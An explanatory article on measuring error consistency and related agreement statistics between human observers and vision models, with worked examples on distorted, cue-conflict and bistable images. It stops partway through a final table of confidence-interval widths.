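# Error consistency between humans and vision models on ambiguous images

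## Ambiguous images, and when an answer counts as an error

Error consistency measures how far two observers, whether people or computer vision models, succeed and fail on the same images, after correcting for chance agreement. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers use it to find out whether models identify objects in pictures the way people do. People and models both make few mistakes on clear photographs, so most of these comparisons rely on ambiguous images, which support more than one reading or have content that is hard to make out. Examples include a photograph of a dog under heavy noise and the duck-rabbit, an old drawing whose outline can be seen as either animal.

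Suppose two observers look at the same 100 images and each names 80 correctly, but they never miss the same image. Both are right on 60 images and both are wrong on none, so their results match on 60. Two unrelated observers with the same accuracy would match on about 68 by chance, and two who missed the same 20 images would match on all 100. Accuracy is 80% in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether the images that are hard for one observer are also hard for the other.

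In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency as a way to compare people with neural networks. They credit the underlying idea to David Green, who studied hearing in the 1960s. Green argued that psychophysics, the experimental study of how stimuli relate to perception, should predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. He called this "molecular" analysis, and called analysis that averages over many trials "molar". He also expected accuracy to stop being a useful test of models once the models became good. A table of how often an observer mistakes cats for dogs is molar too, like accuracy, because two observers can each mistake five cats for dogs without mistaking the same five.

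### Which images have a correct answer

To compare errors image by image, researchers must know which answers are wrong for each image. Only some ambiguous images have a correct answer. For the others, researchers can measure response agreement, which is how often two observers give the same label. They can also shift an image gradually from one reading to the other and plot the share of each answer along the way, a curve called a psychometric function. Or they can collect answers from many people and compare the full distribution of labels.

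| Kind of image | What it is | Is there a correct answer? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | A photograph with a known label under noise, blur, lost contrast or similar | Yes, the original label | Error consistency |
| Cue-conflict | The shape of one object with the surface texture of another | Only by convention: the shape | Error consistency under that convention; share of shape answers |
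| Bistable | A picture with two incompatible readings, neither of them wrong | No | Response agreement; psychometric function |
| Artificially blended | A synthetic picture between two categories | Near the ends, but not in the middle | Psychometric function; answer distribution |
| Natural, with divided annotators | An unaltered photograph to which people give different labels | Sometimes, though the picture may not settle it | Answer distribution |

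Errors are easy to identify on distorted images because the experimenter starts with a labelled photograph, and the label stays correct at every level of distortion. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, distorted photographs in twelve ways, including adding noise, blurring, rotating and reducing contrast in steps from 100% to 1%. Answering "chair" for a bird at 1% contrast is still an error, even if nobody can see the bird. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, adapted these twelve distortions and added five other kinds of altered image, including sketches, outlines and silhouettes. These 17 kinds of image make up the model-vs-human benchmark, and for nearly all of them the correct answer is the object in the source picture.

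Cue-conflict images are the exception. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of them with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. A typical image has the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. Participants read in their instructions that "there is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression". People in the other experiments could earn a bonus for accuracy, but those who saw cue-conflict images could not, because the images had no correct answer.

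To score errors on these images, researchers must therefore decide which answer to count as correct. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues count an answer as correct if it names the shape. Human behaviour supports this choice, since 95.9% of the human answers that named either the shape or the texture named the shape. But it is still a convention, and it affects the scores. The ten human observers were between 62% and 86% accurate, and the convolutional networks (the standard type of vision model at the time) between 12% and 27%. Much of the human error came from answers that named neither object, because many of the pictures were hard to recognise. A network, however, can be marked wrong for correctly identifying the elephant skin.

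The convention also affects which answers count as shared errors. If a person calls the elephant-skinned cat a bear and a network calls it an elephant, both are wrong by shape. Error consistency counts this as a match because it compares only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the same answers are scored by texture, the network is right and the person is still wrong, so they no longer match.

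There is little reason to treat one reading of a bistable image as correct. If a person reports a duck and a model reports a rabbit, they disagree, but neither has made an error. Researchers could still declare one reading of each image correct and calculate error consistency, but the result would depend on which readings they chose. Suppose a person and a model view 100 bistable images and choose the same reading on 80. Under one set of declared answers, both are right on all 80 of those images and each is right on half of the other 20, so each has an accuracy of 90%. At that accuracy, they would be expected to match by chance on 82 images, where a match means both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency, usually written κ, is zero at chance and one for perfect consistency, and here it is −0.11. If the declared answer is reversed for 40 of the 80 images on which they agree, both accuracies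 fall to 50%, the matches expected by chance fall to 50, and κ rises to 0.6, although the responses are the same. Response agreement is 80% in both cases, so it is safer to report, though it also needs to be corrected for chance.

An experimenter can synthesise a series of blended images that changes gradually from a cat to a dog. At either end, the source category can serve as the correct answer. In the middle, the experimenter knows the proportions of the mixture, but they do not determine whether "cat" or "dog" is correct, so neither answer can be counted as an error. The experimenter can still compare where along the series each observer switches from "cat" to "dog", and how abruptly.

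Annotators disagree about natural photographs for different reasons. If they split over whether a distant animal in poor light is a fox, there is a correct answer, and a record made at the time could settle it. But when they split because the picture contains both a desk and a keyboard, both labels may be correct. A dataset that takes the majority label as the truth counts the minority's answers as mistakes, and marks a model wrong for an answer that 40% of people might give. Recording the full distribution of answers preserves this disagreement.

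### How people see bistable images

People who look at a bistable image report one reading at a time. After a while the other reading replaces it, although the picture has not changed. Besides the duck-rabbit, the standard examples are the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that a viewer can see from above or below, and Rubin's vase, which a viewer can see as a vase or as two faces in profile. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) separates two questions that cognitive scientists ask about these images: why a viewer starts with one reading, and why the readings then switch, seemingly at random.

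The leading explanation of switching is that the neural connections producing the current reading become fatigued, and the rival reading takes over. Other accounts attribute the switch to random noise in the brain, or to slight cues in the picture that the viewer does not consciously notice. These are all "bottom-up" explanations, which start from the stimulus and the early stages of its processing. They are incomplete, because people can also exert some control over which reading they see, and attention and motivation affect the switching. Explanations that start from the viewer's expectations or intentions are called "top-down".

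Past experience and the details of a drawing also affect which reading people see first. People more often look at cubes from above, and this shapes how they first see a Necker cube. Takashima and colleagues showed 70 people eight versions of Rubin's vase. People favoured the two faces when the profiles differed from each other, and the vase when the faces merged into a continuous background. Panagopoulou and colleagues later used this study as a benchmark for models.

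*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence on what affects which animal people report seeing in the duck-rabbit. A fairly small rotation can change the answer, and so can the point where people fix their gaze. Gaze near the beak goes with the duck, and gaze near the rabbit's mouth goes with the rabbit. Language, expectation and accompanying sounds also influence the answer, and the effects of visual and contextual factors can be roughly additive. A single human answer to a bistable image is thus a sample from a process that depends on angle, gaze and context. The same person might well give a different answer a minute later, and a comparison with a model has to allow for that. An experimenter can also rotate the picture a degree at a time and fit a psychometric function to the answers. The angle at which the two readings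 are equally common then provides a point of comparison that does not require either reading to be correct.

### The kinds of model

A convolutional network passes small filters across an image in many layers. On the usual account, early layers detect local features such as edges, and later layers combine them into larger parts and whole objects. Most of the networks in these comparisons were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

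A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with a mechanism called attention instead of convolutions. Attention lets every patch influence how every other patch is processed, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layers on.

Image-text models learn from pictures paired with written descriptions. The best-known, OpenAI's CLIP, places images and texts in a shared numerical space, with matching pairs close together and mismatched pairs far apart. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each candidate label and selecting the label whose text is closest.

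A multimodal model is a language model that also accepts images and answers in text. In the LLaVA family, for example, a CLIP encoder processes the image, and a learned module converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels, such a model can reply "a duck, or perhaps a rabbit". The wording of the question also becomes part of the experiment.

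### The standard laboratory task

Most of the human answers to distorted and cue-conflict images come from one task, which a group at the University of Tübingen developed. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that lasts 2.2 seconds. A square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the viewer's gaze. The image follows for 200 milliseconds, and then a patch of random noise, the mask, for another 200. The viewer then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. Five are animals, such as dog and elephant, five are vehicles, such as car and boat, and six are everyday objects, such as chair and knife.

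The categories are broad because people naturally say "dog" rather than name the breed, whereas ImageNet distinguishes more than a hundred breeds. To give a network the same task, the researchers map its 1,000 categories onto the 16. In the 2018 distortion experiments, Geirhos and colleagues added up a network's probabilities for all the breeds to get a score for "dog". *Beyond accuracy* uses the average instead, so that a category doesn't score higher just because it has many subdivisions.

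The brief exposure is meant to make the comparison fairer. In a standard convolutional network, information runs once from the image to the answer. The brain also has abundant feedback connections from later visual areas to earlier ones, and a longer look gives them more time to act. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2015) explains the effect of its noise mask with the "interruption theory", which holds that processing the mask cuts off processing of the picture before feedback can modify it. That mask came 50 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the paper puts the relevant feedback signals at roughly 40 to 120 milliseconds. The mask in the Tübingen task arrives after 200 milliseconds, which leaves time for some of that feedback, so the task limits the brain's advantage but is unlikely to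 remove it.

The images also need to be difficult because error consistency can only be measured when observers make errors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people and networks both score about 96% in the 16-category task, so an observer misses only about six images in a set of 160, which is too few to show a pattern. Images that are too difficult are no better, because guessing alone gives 6.25% accuracy, and answers near that level reflect the observer's habits more than the content of the picture. Under strong noise, one of the networks in the 2018 experiments answered "bottle" to almost everything, so its few correct answers showed only which pictures contained bottles.

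The observers must also see identical images. In the 2018 experiments, different people saw different images, which was enough to measure average accuracy but not to make a molecular comparison. For the model-vs-human benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran the twelve distortions again, showing the same images to several observers. The full benchmark contains 85,120 trials from 90 people. They chose to test a few observers on many trials each, in a darkened room with a calibrated screen, rather than a large online crowd. This design suits error consistency, which compares long sequences of answers from pairs of observers, but it works poorly for images without a correct answer, because the answers of five or ten people give little indication of how a larger population would divide.

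## How error consistency is calculated

Two observers classify the same images, and the researcher codes each answer 1 if it matches the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. This leaves one string of ones and zeros for each observer, whether they chose from 16 categories or 1,000.

Suppose a person and a model each label 100 images. The person is right on 80 and the model on 70, and their results combine like this:

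| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two match on the 62 images that both got right and the 12 that both got wrong, so the observed share of matches is 0.74. Despite its name, error consistency counts shared successes and shared errors equally.

The next step is to work out how many matches chance would produce. If the model's errors had nothing to do with the person's, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which adds up to 0.62. For any two accuracies p₁ and p₂:

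expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, κ is 0.12/0.38, or about 0.32, so the pair's agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to matching on every image. The correction for chance matters most when both observers are good at the task. Athreya and Malladi (2026) point out in *More Accurate, Less Human* that two unrelated observers who are each 95% right match on 90.5% of images.

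One way to picture chance agreement is to scatter the model's 30 errors at random over the 100 images. With its errors scattered, the model in the example would disagree with the person on 38 images on average. The real model disagrees on 26, and 26/38 is about 0.68, which is 1 − κ. *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of models and people on questions about pictures, does this scattering by simulation, with 100 artificial responders for each model.

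Athreya and Malladi also rewrite κ in terms of covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is the share of images both got right minus the share both would get right by chance, 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06, and κ is twice that divided by (1 − expected agreement). In this form, κ measures whether the model and the person tend to get the same images wrong. The formula can also use the share of a group that got each image right in place of one person's ones and zeros. Geirhos and colleagues instead compare the model with each person separately and average the results. Athreya and Malladi tried both methods on 45 models that named objects from silhouettes, and the two scores differed by at most 0.013.

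Any difficulty that observers share raises κ, including difficulty the experimenter created. Suppose half the images are mildly distorted and both observers get 95% of them right, while the other half are severely distorted and both get 10% right. Within each half, their errors are unrelated, so κ is 0. If the researcher pools all the images, κ is 0.72, because both observers do well on the first half and badly on the second. The model-vs-human benchmark avoids this problem by calculating κ separately at each strength of each distortion and then averaging the results.

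### How unequal accuracy limits the score

If a person is right on 80 of 100 images and a model is right on 70, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 90. This happens when the model misses all 20 images that the person missed and ten more, which gives a κ of 0.74. If they never miss the same image, their errors fall on 50 different images and they match on the other 50, which gives a κ of −0.32. In general, for two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the share of matches lies between |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and 1 − |p₁ − p₂|.

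The table gives the limits for a person who is 80% right.

| Model's accuracy | Matches expected by chance | Lowest possible κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.32 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

If a model classifies 99 of 100 images correctly, κ depends on whether the person also got the remaining image wrong. κ is 0.08 if they did and −0.02 if they didn't. Even the higher value is close to 0, which is what we would expect if the model's and the person's errors were independent.

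A perfect observer scores 0. If the model gets every image right, it matches the person only on the 80 images that the person got right, which is also the number expected by chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove this for any accuracy of the other observer in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, and the same holds for an observer who is always wrong. The score is undefined for two perfect observers because the formula divides zero by zero. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that this creates a trade-off across the whole model-vs-human benchmark, because a model's consistency with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%.

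A κ of 1 requires equal accuracies. A κ of −1 requires both observers to be right exactly half the time, each on the images that the other misses. Geirhos and colleagues published looser limits that depend only on the expected share of matches. When that share is 0.62, their formula allows any κ from −0.34 to 1. Two observers who are each about 74.5% right have this expected share, and they could reach a κ of 1 by matching on every image.

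These limits affect how to read published scores. In Geirhos and colleagues' study, people averaged about 78% correct on cue-conflict images scored by shape, and convolutional networks about 18%. At those accuracies κ cannot exceed 0.12, whatever the pattern of errors. The most and least accurate people, at 86% and 62%, could reach 0.42 with each other. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency between people and networks in that study to unequal accuracy. The low scores are still correct, since a network that fails on most of the images people recognise does differ from people. But accuracy already shows that difference, and κ is supposed to add information beyond accuracy.

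A researcher could rescale κ between its limits, as Safak (2020) proposes in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*. Dividing the example's κ of 0.32 by its maximum of 0.74 gives 0.43. Rescaling cannot make up for having too few errors, though. For the model that is 99% right, the result on a single image would determine whether the score was the best possible or the worst.

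### Error consistency as copying

Klein and colleagues interpret κ more concretely with a model in which the second observer copies the first observer's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of images copied.

κ can be read as the share of results that one observer copies from the other, if the rest match only at the chance rate. Copied results always match, so if the copied share is c, the observed share of matches is c + (1 − c) × expected. Subtracting the expected share leaves c × (1 − expected), and dividing by (1 − expected) leaves c. For example, two observers who are both 80% right and have a κ of 0.5 match on 84% of images, as they would if one copied half of the other's results. The copied share is easier to understand than κ alone, though no real model copies from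 people in this way.

Unequal accuracies bring in a correction factor. If p₁ is the accuracy of the observer who supplies the copied results, then:

κ = copied share × 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − expected)

In the worked example, with the model copying from the person, the factor is 0.32/0.38 = 0.84, so the copied share is 0.375, a little above κ. The model is right on 64% of the images where it doesn't copy, which brings its overall accuracy to 70%. If the person copies from the model instead, the factor is 1.11 and the copied share is 0.29. A researcher who reports a copied share must therefore state who is copying whom, although κ is the same in both directions.

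The factor disappears if the person is right exactly half the time. The expected share of matches is then 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, and κ equals the share of the person's results that the model copies. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images so that people give as many correct as incorrect answers. This makes κ easier to interpret, but the ceiling remains. If the person is right 50% of the time and the model 90%, κ cannot exceed 0.2, because copying more than a fifth of the person's results would make the model wrong on more than 10% of the images.

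People's accuracy has to average 50% across the set but vary between images. Ideally, people almost always recognise half of the images and almost always miss the other half. If they instead have a 50% chance of recognising each image, their average accuracy is still 50%, but no image is harder than any other, so the covariance between their accuracy and the model's is zero.

For practical work, the same paper suggests a different target for human accuracy, about 75% and never above 90%, partly because participants lose motivation when they fail too often. Accuracy near either extreme also widens the confidence intervals. At 75%, the correction is small, with a factor of 0.83 for a model that is 60% right and 1.25 for one that is 90% right, so the same κ would mean a different copied share for each model.

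### Which wrong answer an observer gives

After the coding step, calling a bear a cat and calling it a book count as the same mistake. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) object that most people would not regard these two errors as equal. They compare the problem to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may both have found it hard. If they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be misleading.

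Misclassification agreement applies Cohen's kappa to the wrong labels, using only the images that both observers got wrong. The observed agreement is the share of these images on which both gave the same wrong label. To get the expected agreement, the researcher finds the share of each observer's wrong answers that went to each label, multiplies the two observers' shares for each label, and adds up the products.

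In the worked example, both observers were wrong on 12 images. Suppose each observer answered "cat", "dog" and "bear" four times each on those images, and the two gave the same wrong label on eight of them. The observed share of matching labels is 0.67 and the share expected by chance is 0.33, so misclassification agreement is 0.5. If they had never given the same label, misclassification agreement would be −0.5. Error consistency is 0.32 in both cases.

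Xu and colleagues calculated error consistency and misclassification agreement for many pairs of people and models on images from the model-vs-human benchmark. Some pairs scored high on one measure and low on the other. Most pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement came from severely distorted images, where both observers did badly. They misclassified the same images but gave them different labels, as would happen if they were guessing. Pairs with low error consistency but high misclassification agreement were mostly accurate. Accurate pairs share few errors, so their misclassification agreement is calculated from only a few images.

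A single score can also combine the two questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for comparing language models on multiple-choice questions. It counts a match only when both observers give the same answer, and it sets the chance level by assuming that an independent observer spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If a model reports probabilities, the score also uses them. With 16 options and the single answers in the worked example, the expected share of matches is 0.56 + 0.06/15, or 0.564. The score is 0.31 if the two observers chose the same wrong label on eight of the 12 images that both missed, and 0.13 if they did so on none of them.

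These measures all require that both observers saw the same images. Class-level error divergence does not. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) define it in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, building on a distance from the 2024 paper, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each true category, count how often an observer gave each wrong label.
2. Add 0.5 to the count for every label, to avoid zeros, and turn the counts into shares.
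3. Compare the two observers' shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.
4. Average over the categories, giving more weight to those with more errors.

If one observer mistakes bears only for dogs, and the other mistakes them equally often for dogs and elephants, the divergence for bears is 0.31 before half an answer is added to each label's count. With 16 labels, this adds eight artificial answers per category. If an observer makes only four errors on bears, the artificial answers outnumber the real ones, which is partly why two observers with few errors will look alike.

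The measure is what David Green called molar, meaning that it uses responses pooled over many trials, so researchers can apply it to old experiments for which only a confusion table survives. Xu and colleagues used it to compare the mistakes people make under different types and strengths of distortion.

The choice between these measures can change which model appears closer to people. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared a vision transformer and a convolutional network with people on cue-conflict images. The transformer was closer to people by error consistency, but the convolutional network was closer when they compared how often each observer made each of the 240 possible confusions among 16 categories.

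### Kappa on the labels themselves

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how well two raters agree when sorting the same items into categories. In this original use, kappa doesn't require a correct answer. The observed value is the share of images to which both observers give the same label. For the expected value, the researcher takes each label, multiplies the two observers' shares of images they gave that label, and adds up the products.

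Kappa on labels is a natural way to correct response agreement for chance. Suppose a person and a model look at 100 drawings of the duck-rabbit. Each answers "duck" on 60, and they give the same answer on 80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

Kappa can mislead when a set contains several kinds of figure. If two observers see 50 duck-rabbits and 50 versions of Rubin's vase, and each tosses a coin to choose between the two readings of every picture, they will agree on about half the images. But each of the four labels makes up about a quarter of the answers, so the expected agreement calculated from the label frequencies is only a quarter. Kappa is then about 0.33, even though both observers chose at random. Researchers should therefore calculate kappa separately for each kind of figure.

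Kappa on labels also tends to be low when one label dominates. In *SpecEval* (2025), raters judged most of the language model answers compliant with a set of rules, and their kappas were low for this reason. The same would happen with drawings that nearly everyone sees as ducks. If two observers each answer "duck" on 95 of 100 such drawings and agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16, because they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance.

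Kappa fails most seriously on the most ambiguous images. If every drawing splits people 50:50, half of them agree with any answer a model gives, so the observed agreement is 0.5. The expected agreement is also 0.5, so kappa is 0. This is true for a model that always answers "duck", one that answers at random with equal probability, and one that reproduces human perception exactly, including the probability of each reading. In a large group, the average pair of people also scores about 0, so comparing the models with human-human agreement doesn't distinguish them either.

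This follows from the covariance form of κ. With two labels, Athreya and Malladi's algebra still works if "duck" replaces "right", so κ depends on whether the model says "duck" more often on the drawings where more people do. If the share of people who see a duck is the same for every drawing, the covariance is 0, and so is κ. An even split is the clearest case, but every model would also get a 0 on a set in which every drawing splits people 70:30.

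Near this limit, kappa can be higher for the less human-like model. Suppose 60% of people see a duck in half of the drawings, and 40% see one in the other half. Two people then agree 52% of the time and have a kappa of 0.04, and a model that varied its answers as people do would get the same score. A model that always gave the majority's reading would agree with people 60% of the time and score 0.2, although no person answers so predictably.

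Telling these models apart requires repeated answers from each model and a comparison with the full distribution of human answers. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), which tests multimodal models on content that people judge differently, does this when its annotators disagree. It averages each model's answers over five runs and compares the result with the average human label. A model scores well if it divides its answers as people do, and badly if it gives the same answer every time when people are evenly split.

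## How noise in human answers limits the measure

People change their answers on distorted images too, even though only one answer is correct. In *Decision-margin consistency*, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) measured how often this happens. They repeated an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues that used 160 photographs reduced to their edges, and recruited 45 people online to sort them into the usual 16 categories. Each person saw 80 of the pictures twice, for 50 milliseconds each time. A given picture always came with the same noise mask, so a different mask could not explain a changed answer.

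The participants were right on about 80% of trials. The κ between a person's first and second answers was 0.54. The κ between two different people was 0.31, close to the 0.32 from the original experiment. Because people also disagree with their own earlier answers, a κ of 0.31 between two people doesn't necessarily mean that they see the pictures very differently. Lapses of attention, noise in perception and guessing could all contribute to this inconsistency.

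Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement between people is noise. When two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their strings of ones and zeros, so corrections for noise in correlations also apply to κ. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) describes a correction by Rajalingham and colleagues that divides the correlation between two observers by the square root of the product of their self-correlations. In the edge experiment, people's answers correlated at 0.55 with their own repeated answers and at 0.33 with other people's, which gives 0.33/0.55 = 0.60. This estimates how well two people would agree about which pictures are hard if each saw every picture many times. The limited data available fit this estimate. Averaging each person's two answers raised the correlation between people from 0.33 to 0.43, as the same reasoning predicts.

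Noise therefore explains much of the disagreement between people, but 0.60 is well below 1, so some pictures are probably harder for some people than for others. The estimate could be too low, because people who remember their first answer will repeat it even if they see the picture differently the second time.

Alvarez and Konkle square the self-correlation of 0.55 to get 0.31, and conclude that up to 69% of the variance in single answers is noise. That is probably an overestimate, because the correlation between two halves of a dataset is already the share of variance that a perfect model could explain, as van Bree and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*. Without squaring, the noise comes to about 45%.

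Averaging over people removes most of this noise. Across pictures, the share of people who were right the first time correlated at 0.937 with the share who were right the second time, even though only 22 or 23 people saw each picture. The same people answered both times, so the correlation between two different groups would probably be slightly lower.

It takes far more answers to measure one person's accuracy on a picture than to rank pictures by difficulty across a group. In Alvarez and Konkle's simulations, a person who recognises a picture 75% of the time would have to see it about 300 times before the estimate was reliably within five percentage points. After ten viewings, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 100%. But 20 to 40 people, each answering once, are enough to rank a set of pictures by difficulty, and the estimates correlate above 0.9 with the true values.

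Some datasets, such as *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of altered photographs, have only one human answer per image because no two participants saw the same image. If that answer is wrong, there is no way to tell whether most people would have got it wrong or that participant made a one-off mistake.

### Why human-human consistency is not a ceiling

Researchers usually compare a model's κ with human-human consistency. A model can exceed that value if its answers are less noisy than a person's.

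Suppose people have a 70% chance of recognising each image in one half of a set and a 30% chance for each image in the other half. On any image, two people are both right or both wrong with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Each is right half the time overall, so chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is 0.08/0.5, or 0.16. A model that is always right on the easier half and always wrong on the harder half matches a person on 70% of images, so its κ with that person is 0.2/0.5, or 0.40.

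The model scores higher because only one of the two observers is noisy, whereas both are when two people are compared. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that the best possible prediction of a noisy measurement is its average value for each image, and that this prediction correlates with the measurement at the square root of the measurement's reliability (the share of variance that is not noise). This is why the model's score, 0.40, is the square root of the score between two people, 0.16.

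A model's κ with a person cannot always reach the square root of the κ between two people, because the model is either right or wrong on each image. If the chance of recognising an image varied evenly from 0% to 100% across the set, two people would have a κ of 0.33, whose square root is 0.58. The best possible model would be right on every image that most people recognise and wrong on the others, and its κ with a person would be 0.50.

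A model can also match human-human consistency while missing much of the human pattern. In the example with two halves, suppose there are 100 images and a noiseless model is right on 35 of the 50 easier ones and 15 of the 50 harder ones. Its κ with a person is 0.16, the same as between two people, yet on 30 images it is right where most people are wrong or wrong where most people are right. Human-human consistency is a reasonable target for a model meant to agree with people as well as another person does, but it is too low for one meant to predict which images people find hard.

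Other studies of human judgement calculate the ceiling differently. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) predicts each participant's answers from the group average. Including that participant's own answers in the average gives an upper bound on what a model could achieve, and leaving them out gives a lower bound.

A ceiling can also be calculated when there is no correct answer. Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023), in *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, asked people to name the emotion in randomly generated facial animations. A model that gives one fixed answer per animation cannot agree with everyone when people choose different emotions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the average ceiling was 0.88 and the models averaged 0.68. Better models could therefore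 gain at most 0.20 on average, and no model that gives one fixed answer per animation could gain the remaining 0.12.

Variation between models can also lower the ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares ten model variants' predictions of how authentic people judge images to be. It multiplies the human ceiling by the square root of the average correlation between the variants, so a weaker correlation lowers the ceiling.

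Ceilings estimated from different people tend to be too low. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found this for brain recordings in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. The usual methods treat several people's recordings as repeats of one measurement, so they count real differences between people as noise. One method also extrapolates to a very large number of people, assuming that the estimate levels off quickly. This assumption also makes its ceiling too low, which may explain why researchers often report models that score above it. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound, capped at 1. In the example with two halves, a model with a κ of 0.12 would have a range of 0.12 to 0.75 if human-human consistency served as the bound. Dividing by the true ceiling of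 0.40 gives the model a score of 0.30.

### Decision-margin consistency

κ treats a model that narrowly prefers "dog" to "cat" in the same way as one that ranks "cat" last. Alvarez and Konkle's alternative, decision-margin consistency, keeps this information. It comes from signal detection theory, which describes a choice as a comparison between noisy amounts of evidence for each option. The calculation has three steps:

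1. For each image, take the model's score for the correct label and subtract its highest score for any wrong label. If "cat" is correct and scores 7, and the runner-up "dog" scores 5, the margin is 2. If "dog" scores 8 instead, the margin is −1. The published formula also divides by √2, which makes no difference to the final result.
2. For people, whose internal evidence is not observable, use the share who were right on the image.
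3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers across all images.

To calculate the human-human values, Alvarez and Konkle split the participants into two groups and correlated the groups' shares of correct answers. An average over half the participants is noisier than one over all of them, so they adjusted the correlation upwards with the standard Spearman–Brown correction. They repeated this for every possible split and averaged the results.

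They applied both measures to the silhouettes, edge images and cue-conflict images from *Beyond accuracy*, using a range of models trained on ImageNet. The pattern was the same in all three experiments:

| Comparison | Change from κ to decision-margin consistency |
|---|---|
| Human-human | Large rise, from below model-model to above it |
| Model-model | Clear rise, because margins carry more information than right or wrong |
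| Human-model | Slight rise |

Human-human agreement rose much more than human-model agreement, so Alvarez and Konkle conclude that the gap between people and models is larger than κ had indicated. Part of this increase arises because the human-human value compares the averages of two large groups, which will agree closely even if the individuals in them differ. In the repeat experiment, the group averages correlated at 0.937, while the noise-corrected estimate for two individuals was 0.60. The model-model value compares individual networks. To show that people are more alike than models, researchers would need to average over groups of models too, or compare individuals on both sides.

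The low human-model value is stronger evidence because noisy human answers, which could explain part of a low κ, can explain much less of a low score once the researchers average over enough people. However, Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits. The share of people who are right cannot go above 100%, while a model's margin can keep growing, so even a model that ranked the images exactly as people do might not reach 1. A rank correlation would avoid this. Alvarez and Konkle also assume that people have no bias towards particular answers. If many people click "bottle" when unsure, hard pictures of bottles will look easier than they are.

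A related method, decision variable correlation, uses two observers' choices to estimate how closely their internal evidence varies together. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* adapts it to the internal representations of networks.

Decision-margin consistency needs a correct label, which bistable images don't have. A researcher could adapt it to these images by correlating the difference between a model's "duck" and "rabbit" scores with the share of people who see a duck. As with kappa on labels, this would only work if the share varied between drawings.

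### Confidence intervals and model rankings

κ also depends on which images happen to be in the test. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. From a test of 100 images, the researcher draws 100 at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some images appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates κ, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the person and model in the earlier worked example, who had a κ of 0.32 on 100 images, this range would be roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

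Klein and colleagues used their copying model to simulate pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5. With 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between human-human and human-model consistency on the model-vs-human benchmark. The table gives approximate interval widths for the same true κ when both observers are equally accurate, calculated with a standard large-sample formula.

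| Accuracy of both observers | 160 images | 400 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
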